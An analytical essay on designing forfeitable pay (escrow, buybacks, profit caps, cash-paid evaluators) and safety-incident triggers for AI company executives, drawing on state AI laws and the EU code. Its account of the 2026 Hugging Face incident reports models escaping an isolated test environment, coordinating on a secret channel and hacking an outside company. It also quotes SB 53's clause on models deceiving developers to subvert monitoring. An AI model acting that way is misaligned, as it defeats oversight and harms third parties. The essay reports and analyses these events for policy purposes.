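In an escrow, a neutral third party holds money until someone meets agreed conditions. Buyers of companies often leave part of the price in escrow in case the seller's claims turn out to be false. An AI company could do the same with part of what an executive receives in a tender offer.

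The company usually controls these sales and can set their terms. The Decoder reported that Anthropic set a minimum tenure for sellers in its 2025 buyback and capped how much each could sell. The sums have since grown, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that holders sold 179.9 million shares for about $4.66 billion in the April 2026 tender offer. An escrow of 40 percent of every seller's proceeds would have held back almost $1.9 billion, although covering only senior decision-makers would make more sense.

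Suppose an executive sells $20 million of shares and 40 percent of the money goes into escrow for four years. Leaving aside tax and interest, if a trigger occurs in year three, the company takes the full $8 million in escrow.

| | Unrestricted sale | Sale with escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Cash she receives immediately | $20 million | $12 million |
| Money in escrow when the trigger occurs | – | $8 million |
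| Amount the company can take without pursuing her | – | $8 million |
| What she keeps | $20 million | $12 million |
| What she would keep if the trigger occurred in year five | $20 million | $20 million |

After an executive's unrestricted sale of equity, the company could recover money only if she had signed a clawback agreement, and it might have to sue her for it.

Unlike unvested shares, the cash in escrow keeps its value if the company collapses, so losing it would still cost her $8 million.

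But $8 million is not enough to change her decision in the earlier example, where skipping safety tests was worth $5 million to her. With a 45 percent chance of discovery in four years and an even chance that the company then acts, she expects to lose:

0.45 × 0.5 × $8 million = $1.8 million

If she also has $20 million of RSUs that vest at the end of the four years, her expected loss rises to $6.3 million, and running the tests becomes the better choice. Escrow therefore works best when added to unvested pay.

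She could avoid the escrow by selling on the stock exchange after the company lists, so this design is useful for OpenAI, which is still private, but too late for Anthropic. The company should invest the escrowed money and pay her the return if no trigger occurs. Without a return, someone who discounts future pay at 10 percent a year would value the $8 million at about two-thirds of that amount.

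### A right to buy shares back at cost

Start-ups commonly keep a right to buy back a founder's unvested shares, at the price she paid, if she leaves early. An AI company could extend this right to vested shares after a safety trigger. The holder would lose:

loss = number of shares × (market price − price paid)

An executive who had exercised options over a million shares at $1.30 each would lose $81.7 million if the company bought them back at that price when the market price was $83. The company should therefore be able to buy back only some of her shares, in proportion to the lapse. RSU holders pay nothing for their shares, so a fair buyback price would at least cover the tax they had paid.

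A company could use this right against anyone who signed an agreement granting it, however long ago her shares vested. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, would enforce the restriction against a buyer after she sells only if the share records state it conspicuously or the buyer actually knew about it. Shares with that restriction could not trade normally on an exchange, so the company would have to combine the right with a holding period. Of the five designs, this one also gives a company the most power over people who have finished earning their shares.

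### A profit cap that falls after a safety failure

OpenAI's old profit cap stayed the same however carefully the company behaved. A cap could instead fall by a fixed fraction, r, after each serious failure. After n failures:

new cap = original cap × (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose an employee's profit units are capped at $40 million, and a failure lowers the cap by a quarter, to $30 million. If her units would otherwise have paid $38 million, she loses $8 million. If they would have paid $15 million, she loses nothing.

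Lowering the cap affects investors as well as staff, which gives investors a reason to press managers about safety. But the punishment is collective, so a researcher who opposed the release loses as much as a colleague with the same units who pushed for it. Ordinary shares have no cap to lower, so listed companies could use this design only for a separate class of profit-sharing units.

In an online debate about pay at AI companies, one participant suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely and massively improved people's lives. This would remove the reward for anything short of success, but staff might wait decades for someone to decide whether it had happened.

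### Founders' vested shares

Anthropic's seven founders each held between 241 and 245 million shares on 30 September 2026, counting some options, according to Financial Express. At the offer price, their combined holdings were worth about $141 billion. The founders have already earned almost all of these holdings, and the company has no vesting condition left to apply to the part they have earned.

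Other shareholders cannot impose such a restriction either. Under Delaware's corporation law, a new restriction binds shares already issued only if their holder agrees to it or votes for it. At Anthropic, the founders also control 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Tech Portal reports that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. But Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

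That leaves three routes.

**Consent.** A founder could agree to make a small part of his stake forfeitable. If an early release raised the value of Dario Amodei's $19.7 billion of vested equity by 1 percent, he would gain $197 million. With a seven-year period and the same chances of discovery and forfeiture as before, the company would need to put about $606 million at risk to outweigh that gain. This is about 7.3 million shares, or 3 percent of his stake.

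The best time to ask founders to accept forfeitable equity is when they want something in return. The Legal 500 notes that the first draft of Anthropic's registration statement had no special voting share for the founders, and a later amendment added one. In exchange, directors could have asked the founders to make some of their shares forfeitable. OpenAI's board will have a similar opportunity before the company lists.

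**A condition on new grants.** The company could offer a founder a new award only if he agreed to make some of his existing shares forfeitable. In 2026, Anthropic gave each of the Amodeis awards worth about $335 million at the offer price, which is a substantial inducement. This condition would not work on Mark Zuckerberg, who takes no share awards from Meta.

A legislature could require anyone who approves the release of a powerful model to keep a minimum sum at risk. This would be easier to defend in court than a law that confiscated shares after a failure, because the US Constitution limits governments' power to take property and states' power to impair existing contracts. Switzerland's court defeat over the Credit Suisse bonuses is another reason to set the rules in advance.

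Such a law does not seem close. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei called for legislation on risk assessments, outside evaluators and government power to halt development. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* mentions no proposal on executive pay in its account of the essay.

### What wage and contract law allow

Many AI employees work in California, which strongly protects earned wages. The leading case on forfeited stock is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, had chosen to take 5 percent of his pay in restricted shares, which were sold at a 25 percent discount and vested after two years. He resigned before they vested, lost the shares and sued for the pay he had given up to get them.

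The court ruled against Schachter. It held that the restricted shares were wages, but that he had not earned full ownership of them because he had not stayed for two years. It said employees earn incentive pay only once they meet the conditions attached to it. A company could use this reasoning to defend a safety condition if the condition was in the award from the start, although the court did not consider a condition about conduct. The court also noted that an employer may not prevent an employee from completing her side of the bargain, so a company could not safely dismiss someone without cause just to stop her shares from vesting.

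Clawback is riskier because California bans employers from taking back wages they have already paid, and employees cannot sign that protection away. If vested shares count as wages, an employee could argue that clawing them back breaks this rule. The company has a better chance of defending the clawback if the contract says the employee has not fully earned the shares until the safety period ends, which is another reason to prefer delayed RSU vesting.

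Stock options may be different. CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not “Wages” in California* (2024) describes a case against the games company Skillz, in which an appeals court held that options are not wages because they are contractual rights to buy shares, with no fixed or ascertainable value. Neither case involved RSUs, which a court might treat like either restricted shares or options.

Delaware's courts enforce forfeiture more readily. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's supreme court let a financial partnership withhold deferred payments from former partners who had joined competitors. The court declined to review whether the terms were reasonable, because the partners had agreed to them. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, it extended this approach to a company's attempt to make a former manager repay what he had made from his RSUs. It did not rule out judicial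 review of an extreme clause imposed on an unsophisticated employee.

Both cases concerned people who left for competitors, but the principle that people should keep their bargains would also support a clear safety clause. But choosing Delaware law may not help against staff in California. If a company requires that choice as a condition of employment, an employee who mainly lives and works in California can usually void it unless her own lawyer helped negotiate it. Executives often have such a lawyer, unlike most junior researchers.

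### Tax on money she has to return

Suppose an executive received $8 million of shares and paid $4 million in tax on them. If the company reclaims the full $8 million, she is $4 million worse off than if she had never received the award, unless she can recover the tax.

Under US tax law, people who repay more than $3,000 of income from an earlier year can reduce their current tax by the amount the income originally added to their bill. But they must have appeared to have an unrestricted right to the money when they received it, and someone who repays because of her own misconduct may struggle to show this. In the UK, a tribunal ruled in 2014 that an employee who had repaid £162,500 of a signing bonus could deduct the repayment from his taxable earnings.

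Making shares forfeitable does not necessarily postpone the tax on them. Under US regulations, a risk of forfeiture is not "substantial" if the employee would lose the shares only by being dismissed for cause or committing a crime, so it does not delay tax on shares she has already received. She could owe millions of dollars in tax on shares she cannot yet sell. A company using a holding period should release enough shares to cover the tax and apply forfeiture only to the rest.

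### Hedging and insurance

An executive can also hedge against losing her pay. Suppose she has 100,000 shares worth $83 each and buys the right to sell that many at $80. If a safety failure cuts the price to $40, that right is worth $4 million. She keeps this money even if the company cancels her shares. A holding period works almost entirely by keeping her exposed to the share price, so a hedge would defeat it. Borrowing against the shares can have a similar effect, because she gets cash now and the lender may be left with the loss.

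An executive cannot hedge cash in escrow this way, but she could insure against forfeiting it. California law partly prevents this by barring insurers from covering losses that the insured person caused wilfully. Insurers can still cover negligence, which probably describes many safety lapses.

Anthropic already bans executives from hedging their shares or pledging them for loans. A forfeiture contract should add a ban on insurance against forfeiture and on compensation for it from the company or anyone else. It could also require the executive to hand over any such payout. A new employer's replacement award is harder to stop, because that employer has not signed the contract.

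### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements, which Vox (2024) revealed on 17 May, show how a company can use the threat of forfeiture to silence critics.

Under OpenAI's separation letter, employees with vested units had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep those units, according to an excerpt quoted by Hasnain. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's finding that the agreement OpenAI then gave them also banned them from criticising the company for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. In two cases that Vox reviewed in its second report, the termination documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

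Sam Altman apologised the day after the first report and said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox's second report cast doubt on these explanations. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the threat. According to Business Insider, Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave OpenAI sweeping power over the equity, though Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the relevant passages. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working at Anthropic, a competitor, alleged in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew.

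OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity is only partly reassuring, because a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, but colleagues with the same worries may have decided they couldn't afford to refuse, and signing it would have stopped them from saying so.

In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked companies not to punish criticism about risk by withholding vested benefits. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the group's complaint that OpenAI had used exit agreements to stop workers from voicing concerns.

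The affair suggests several safeguards for any forfeiture scheme:

- The company should state every trigger when it makes the award and add none when someone leaves.
- Criticising the company, reporting a concern or refusing to sign an exit agreement should never be a trigger.
- Former employees should be able to join tender offers on the same terms as current staff, because a company can make private shares almost worthless to someone by refusing to let her sell.
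- Anyone facing forfeiture should have enough time to respond and money for an independent lawyer.
- Forfeited money should go to victims or a charity, so that the company does not profit from taking it.

Limiting forfeiture to people who approve releases would help even more, because the company then could not take equity from most of the researchers and testers who might need to warn the public about it.

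### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A separate proposal, which AI safety researchers debated online in 2024, would remove equity from the pay of the people who judge whether a model is safe. If they recommend delaying or cancelling a release, the value of their own shares may fall. Paying them in cash would remove this conflict of interest. Bank regulators follow similar reasoning when they separate risk officers' pay from the results of the business those officers oversee.

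Some respondents defended giving evaluators equity. They argued that an evaluator who stands to lose a fortune by raising the alarm is more convincing, because her colleagues can see what she is risking. Equity also means she is paid like other staff, who may be more willing to accept bad news from one of their own.

A company should act on an evaluator's evidence regardless of what she stands to lose by presenting it. Defenders of equity replied that companies' procedures are not that good yet, so credibility and loyalty still matter. This is a fair point, but it considers only the evaluators who speak up. Equity may also persuade others to stay silent or to interpret an unclear result generously, and nobody sees those decisions. One person who set out the case for equity still concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash.

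Cost is a weaker objection. One participant estimated that mid-level technical staff at the largest AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost around $600 million a year for a thousand people, but about $28 million for 50 evaluators. The evaluators might also want extra pay for giving up the chance of a large rise in the share price.

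Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The people who run dangerous-capability tests clearly do, but executives decide what to do with the results, and researchers on other teams may be the first to notice a problem. Moving between teams would also be harder if it meant giving up equity. An evaluator who arrives with many vested shares still has a conflict of interest unless she sells them.

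Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then award a large prize. This would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and people short of money would be easier to pressure. It would also do little to reward an evaluator whose warning prevented the harm that would have proved her right.

A company could make cash pay forfeitable too, by deferring part of an evaluator's cash for several years and cancelling it if she had falsified a test or hidden a result. She would have a reason to do honest work but no stake in whether the model was released. Executives who approve releases should still get equity, because they would be hard to recruit without it, and putting it at risk gives them a reason to listen to the evaluator.

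AI companies have since moved towards outside evaluators. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators don't have to own shares in the company, but they may still judge it leniently if it pays them and can replace them.

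To get around this, Anthropic suggested in October that California pay independent evaluators from a shared fund run by the state, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). A company would have less financial power over the people checking its models, provided that it could not choose them.

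## Which safety events could trigger forfeiture

A forfeiture contract has to name the events that put an executive's pay at risk. Rule 10D-1, the US clawback rule for listed companies, applies when a company restates its accounts, which is easy to establish. AI safety has no equivalent event, but a company could borrow triggers from three US state laws and a European code that now define safety incidents and call for developers to follow a safety framework.

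### Four tests and six candidates

A good trigger should pass four tests:

- Outsiders can verify it. Otherwise directors could ignore a real failure, or invent one to punish a critic.
- It can be traced to decisions. An executive can only respond to the threat if her own choices affect whether she loses pay.
- It is hard to manipulate. The people whose pay is at risk often control the records, the definitions and the timing.
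- It occurs before irreversible harm. Forfeiture deters little if it has to wait for a disaster.

The table applies these tests to six candidates. The ratings are judgements, and several depend on how carefully the company words the contract.

| Candidate trigger | Outsiders can verify it | Traceable to decisions | Hard to manipulate | Before irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally reportable incident | Partly | Weakly | No | Rarely |
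| Release without the tests the safety framework requires | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Materially false or later corrected safety claim | Partly | Yes, if someone signs it | Partly | Sometimes |
| Late or missing incident disclosure | Partly | Yes | Partly | Only for later incidents |
| External auditor's finding of serious weakness | Yes | Partly | Partly | Usually |
| Regulator's final order | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |

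Skipping required tests is the best candidate for triggering forfeiture, though no event meets every criterion. Someone decides to release the model without the tests, and the lapse comes before any harm. The main weakness is that outsiders can't easily see the test records, which an audit would partly solve.

### What the law counts as an incident

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

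- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

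A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

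New York and Illinois adopted almost the same definition. It works poorly as an early warning because only deception by a model can qualify before anyone is harmed. Theft of a model's weights, for example, would not become reportable under the first item until someone was hurt.

The EU's code of practice is broader. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code sets a different reporting deadline for each type of harm, and the developer must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model was involved.

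| Harm involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

These periods start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed. That analysis would be more useful than the first notice to a board deciding who was responsible.

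Some uncertainty remains about the terms because, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) points out, the AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The code also defines a near miss, a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers include patterns of near misses in their reports on serious incidents but do not have to report each near miss separately.

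The American deadlines differ mainly in when they start.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline | Starts when the developer | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
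| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | 72 hours | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's terms come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois followed on 6 July.

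When the reporting period starts matters a good deal for a pay contract. Under California's wording, an executive could argue that nobody had "discovered" an incident because nobody had connected several warnings. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer knows enough to believe an incident has occurred, so ignoring the warnings does not delay it.

#### Why a reportable incident should not cost pay automatically

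A serious incident may not be the fault of anyone at the company. For example, an intelligence agency could steal a model even if the company had followed every rule. A reckless release, meanwhile, might cause no incident for years.

Outsiders would also struggle to check incident reports, because California, New York and Illinois all exempt them from public-records requests, and the states' published summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. The exemption does not stop a company from giving its directors a copy, and a pay contract should require it to. But the developer still decides first whether an event meets the definition, and executives who would lose millions of dollars if it did would have a strong reason to decide that it didn't.

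Companies would therefore do better to respond to a reportable incident by starting an investigation and freezing unvested awards, as UK banks do. A one-year freeze on $20 million costs someone who discounts future pay at 10 percent a year about $1.8 million in today's value, so the company should compensate people for the delay if the investigation clears them.

### Skipped tests, false claims and late reports

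All three state laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and allow penalties for a breach. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and reduces the risks, and how it reviews this work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The laws do not say how strict the framework must be.

The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. For large developers, this report summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Anyone can see if the report is missing, but a summary cannot prove the company tested the model properly. To make this trigger reliable, a company could have a named executive sign a list of completed tests before each release, and keep the underlying records for as long as her pay can still be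 forfeited.

#### The nearest thing to a restatement

The states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about compliance with their frameworks. The bans do not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Although a false safety claim resembles an earnings restatement, in that the company told outsiders something important that was wrong, the no-fault logic of Rule 10D-1 does not apply to it. A company that restates its profits can recalculate a bonus exactly, but nobody can calculate what an executive would have earned if a claim about a model's safety had been accurate. The contract would have to set an amount, and taking a large one from somebody who made an honest mistake would be hard to defend.

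A forfeiture trigger that applied to every correction of a safety claim would discourage companies from making corrections. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly and reports that it cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Six months later, a researcher invents a way of questioning the model that shows it can. The company should correct its claim immediately. Forfeiture should apply if an executive knew the claim was false, had no reasonable basis for it, or left it uncorrected after seeing the new result.

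#### Two dates to compare

Late disclosure is simpler to judge. An investigator compares the date the company learned of an incident with the date it told the authorities. The second date is easy to establish, but the first may depend on internal messages. The EU code helps because it asks developers to keep incident records for at least five years.

This trigger comes too late to prevent the incident, but it can limit the damage, because other developers and potential victims can protect themselves once they know about the incident.

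### Auditors and regulators

Illinois will require independent annual audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and must describe and explain any "material deviations" from the law's requirements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has named senior people to implement them and given those people enough power. This should make it easier to trace a failure to a person.

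The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

These rules reduce the auditor's conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the company can still hire a different auditor next year. An executive who stands to lose $20 million over the words "material deviation" will also argue hard for a milder phrase. A contract could reduce this pressure by giving the company, say, 90 days to fix a serious weakness and requiring forfeiture only if it doesn't, which would give the executive more reason to fix the problem than to dispute the wording.

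A regulator's final order would be much harder to dispute, but the state laws do not provide for one in the usual sense. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaching a framework or failing to report an incident, and only by suing. The trigger would therefore have to be a court judgment or a settlement. Companies often settle without admitting anything, so the contract should state whether a settlement counts. Otherwise, executives could protect their own pay by settling with the company's money. Penalties are capped at $1 million or $3 million per violation, so settling would cost the company little.

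Judgments also take years, so they are better suited to supporting a late clawback than to stopping a dangerous release.

### Two incidents from 2026

#### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

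The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The company disclosed the incident the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

It is unclear whether California's definition covers this incident. Nobody died and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so only the item on deceptive models could apply. The agents coordinated on a secret message board, which looks like deception, but exploiting a software flaw may not be. OpenAI could say that it designed the evaluation to elicit hacking. A regulator could reply that the evaluation was meant to elicit attacks on a test target, not on OpenAI's own controls. They could also disagree about whether the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

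If the incident did count, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to California. The 72-hour limit in the New York and Illinois laws would have expired on 23 July, counting from 20 July, but those laws were not yet in force. The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, clearly treats a severe enough cyberattack as a serious incident, and its five-day reporting limit would have ended on 25 July. It is less clear that the code covers a research model that the company never put on the market.

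If these periods began on 20 July, OpenAI's public notice came well within all of them, and no one would have forfeited pay for late disclosure. But they may have begun earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, says the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. If staff had known enough in June to believe that a reportable incident had occurred, a July disclosure would have been late under the New York and Illinois standard.

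A trigger for skipping required tests before release would not have applied, because OpenAI had not released the research model, and this is a serious gap. A better trigger would cover running a model, inside or outside the company, without the safeguards that the framework requires. This broader trigger might have applied in the weeks before the attack, if the framework required staff to stop when models escaped their test environments. The evidence would have become available on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report.

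Even then, responsibility would have been hard to assign. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI attributed the breach to a systemic failure of both alignment and security. A board could respond as Goldman Sachs did over 1MDB, by cutting senior executives' pay because of the jobs they held.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside review of the incident on the same day as OpenAI's report. The review ran to 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they could say little about the warnings OpenAI had missed before then. The review was valuable, but it was not an audit of compliance, and a forfeiture contract should not let the company choose which weeks an auditor examines.

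OpenAI also corrected its account as it learned more. It disclosed that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarified that some other incidents were unrelated. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that dated corrections like these are not a sign of failure, whereas silently changing the account would have been. A false-claim trigger should make the same distinction, so these corrections alone should not lead to forfeiture.

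#### The Medicare portal

The other case concerns access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of the access in August 2026 and reported it on 10 September.

At least ten days therefore passed, even if OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August. That exceeds both a 72-hour limit and the EU code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. It would also exceed California's 15-day limit if OpenAI knew before 26 August. The only evidence needed is a record of when the right people learned of the access and a copy of the report.

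But a deadline applies only to incidents that someone has a duty to report. Unauthorised access to a government website would meet California's definition only if it caused very serious harm or involved a model deceiving its developer in the way described above. The EU code might not apply to an incident confined to the United States.

| Trigger | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare portal access |
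|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Arguable in California, from 20 July | Doubtful in California |
| Release without required tests | No, though a version covering internal use might have fired before July | No release known to be involved |
| Materially false safety claim | Not on the basis of the corrections | No false claim known |
| Late disclosure | Not from 20 July, but possibly from the earlier warnings | Yes under a 72-hour limit, if the access was reportable |
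| Auditor's finding | Partial outside review on 26 August, but no compliance audit | No audit duty until 2028 |
| Final order | Unlikely for years | Unlikely for years |

A company could do better by writing its own definition of an incident. One sensible definition would cover any case in which the company's model enters an outside system without permission, and the company would have 72 hours to tell the system's owner. This would include both 2026 cases, assuming nobody had authorised the Medicare access. Outsiders could check compliance because the owner would know when the company got in touch. An executive could lose pay if the company missed the deadline, but the intrusion itself would only start an investigation.

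### When measured duties crowd out the rest

Any list of triggers leaves something out. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 theory of multitasking explains why this can make the omitted work suffer. Suppose a head of safety divides her time between running the tests listed in the framework and looking for dangers that nobody has listed. The company can measure the first task but not the second. In a simple version of the theory, she chooses her hours to maximise:

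b₁ × t₁ + b₂ × t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are her hours on listed and unlisted work, b₁ and b₂ are what she gains from an extra hour of each, and C is the personal burden of working, which depends only on her total hours. If b₁ is larger than b₂, moving an hour from unlisted to listed work always leaves her better off, so she ends up spending no time on unlisted dangers.

The company can't measure the unlisted work, so it can't reward it, and the bonus rate for that work, b₂, is zero. To get any of it done, the company must also set b₁, the bonus rate for listed work, to zero and pay the executive a plain salary. She will then do some of both, provided she is willing to work reasonably hard without a bonus. Transocean's injury measure shows the risk of paying bonuses only for the work that can be measured.

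The theory counts less against a pass-or-fail trigger than against a bonus that keeps rising. Suppose the safety team has 1,000 working days before a release and the listed tests take 600. A bonus for each completed test would encourage the team to spend all 1,000 days on easily counted tests. A rule that takes away pay only for skipping listed tests leaves 400 days for other work. But if an earlier release date leaves the team only 600 days, it will have no time for unlisted work.

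Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. For an AI company, this means paying a separate team to look for unexpected dangers, giving it a budget that the release team can't take, and not adjusting its bonuses.

The theory is also an argument against doing nothing, because equity already rewards executives for things that are easy to measure, such as revenue and the share price. A penalty for skipping safety work partly offsets that incentive.

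### Would executives hide incidents?

The main objection to incident triggers is that they punish people for finding problems. An executive who could lose pay after an incident has a reason to classify it as minor, delay the investigation or run fewer tests. The usual reply is that she should lose more pay for hiding an incident than for the incident itself.

That reply is right but incomplete, because she may get away with hiding it. She does better by reporting only if:

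cost of reporting < chance of losing pay for hiding × cost of hiding

Even if an executive would forfeit twice as much pay for hiding an incident as for reporting it, she loses less on average by hiding it when the chance of losing that pay is below 50 percent. If the incident alone costs her all her forfeitable pay, the company has nothing left to take for hiding it.

The safest approach is to take no pay for a promptly reported incident and to reserve forfeiture for concealment and for the lapse that led to the incident. This is still imperfect because a report can expose the lapse, so the company would still need the smaller, fixed penalty described earlier for self-reported lapses.

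US aviation authorities set a precedent by giving up some punishment in return for information they valued more. Pilots who report an inadvertent rule violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations.

A company can also raise the chance of discovery. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and share its contents with officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report. The EU code lets developers promote a healthy risk culture partly through staff incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission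 of wrongdoing. A contract that automatically took pay after every report would undermine that principle.

Weaker testing is harder to prevent than concealment, because someone who never runs a test has no result to hide. Suppose an optional test has a 20 percent chance of revealing a danger, and an executive would lose $6 million in pay if it did. Running the test then costs her $1.2 million on average, while skipping it costs her nothing. Heavier penalties for concealment do not change this. The company should require the most important tests and never take away pay because of a bad result. It could still take pay from someone who saw the result and released the model without the safeguards the framework requires.

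Much of the evidence about missed warnings came from OpenAI's own investigation, which it reported in August. If its executives had expected to lose most of their unvested pay whenever the company admitted a mistake in such a report, it might have disclosed much less. An outside investigator with access to the records would reduce that risk.

### Loosening the framework to avoid a breach

A company can also avoid a breach by changing its rules. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

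A reasonable argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may take the lead. Nothing about the change shows that Anthropic made it to protect anyone's pay, and its executives' known awards do not depend on the policy.

A change to the safety framework would matter a great deal under a forfeiture scheme. Suppose an executive had received an award in January 2026 that she would lose if she continued development in breach of the framework. Continuing without adequate safeguards would have put the award at risk in January, but by March a new version of the framework could have permitted it if a competitor was close behind. She might also have helped to write that version.

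The law does little to prevent this. California, New York and Illinois let developers loosen their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could change a rule, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later, although a regulator might argue that the previously published version still applied. The EU code calls for a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for each update, which creates a useful record but doesn't delay the change.

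Making every loosening of a safety rule a trigger would be a mistake. Some rules turn out to be useless or harmful, and executives would keep them to protect their pay. Companies would also start with weaker frameworks to avoid having to loosen them later.

A delay would work better. For pay purposes, a stricter rule could apply as soon as the company publishes it, and a looser one only after 12 months. Anthropic's old pledge would have still applied to the executive's award until February 2027. She could still decide that competition justified going ahead, but she would have to persuade whoever judges the award instead of relying on the new wording. If a rule became dangerous or impossible to follow, people with no forfeitable pay could approve a change before the 12 months are up.

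Delay does not help if the framework was vague from the start. A promise to carry out "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to breach, and an auditor can check only whether the company kept the promises it made. Executives who help write the framework would have a new reason to prefer vague language. The award contract should therefore include its own short list of required tests and safeguards, so that weakening the public framework does not also weaken the conditions on pay.

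## Who decides that pay is forfeited

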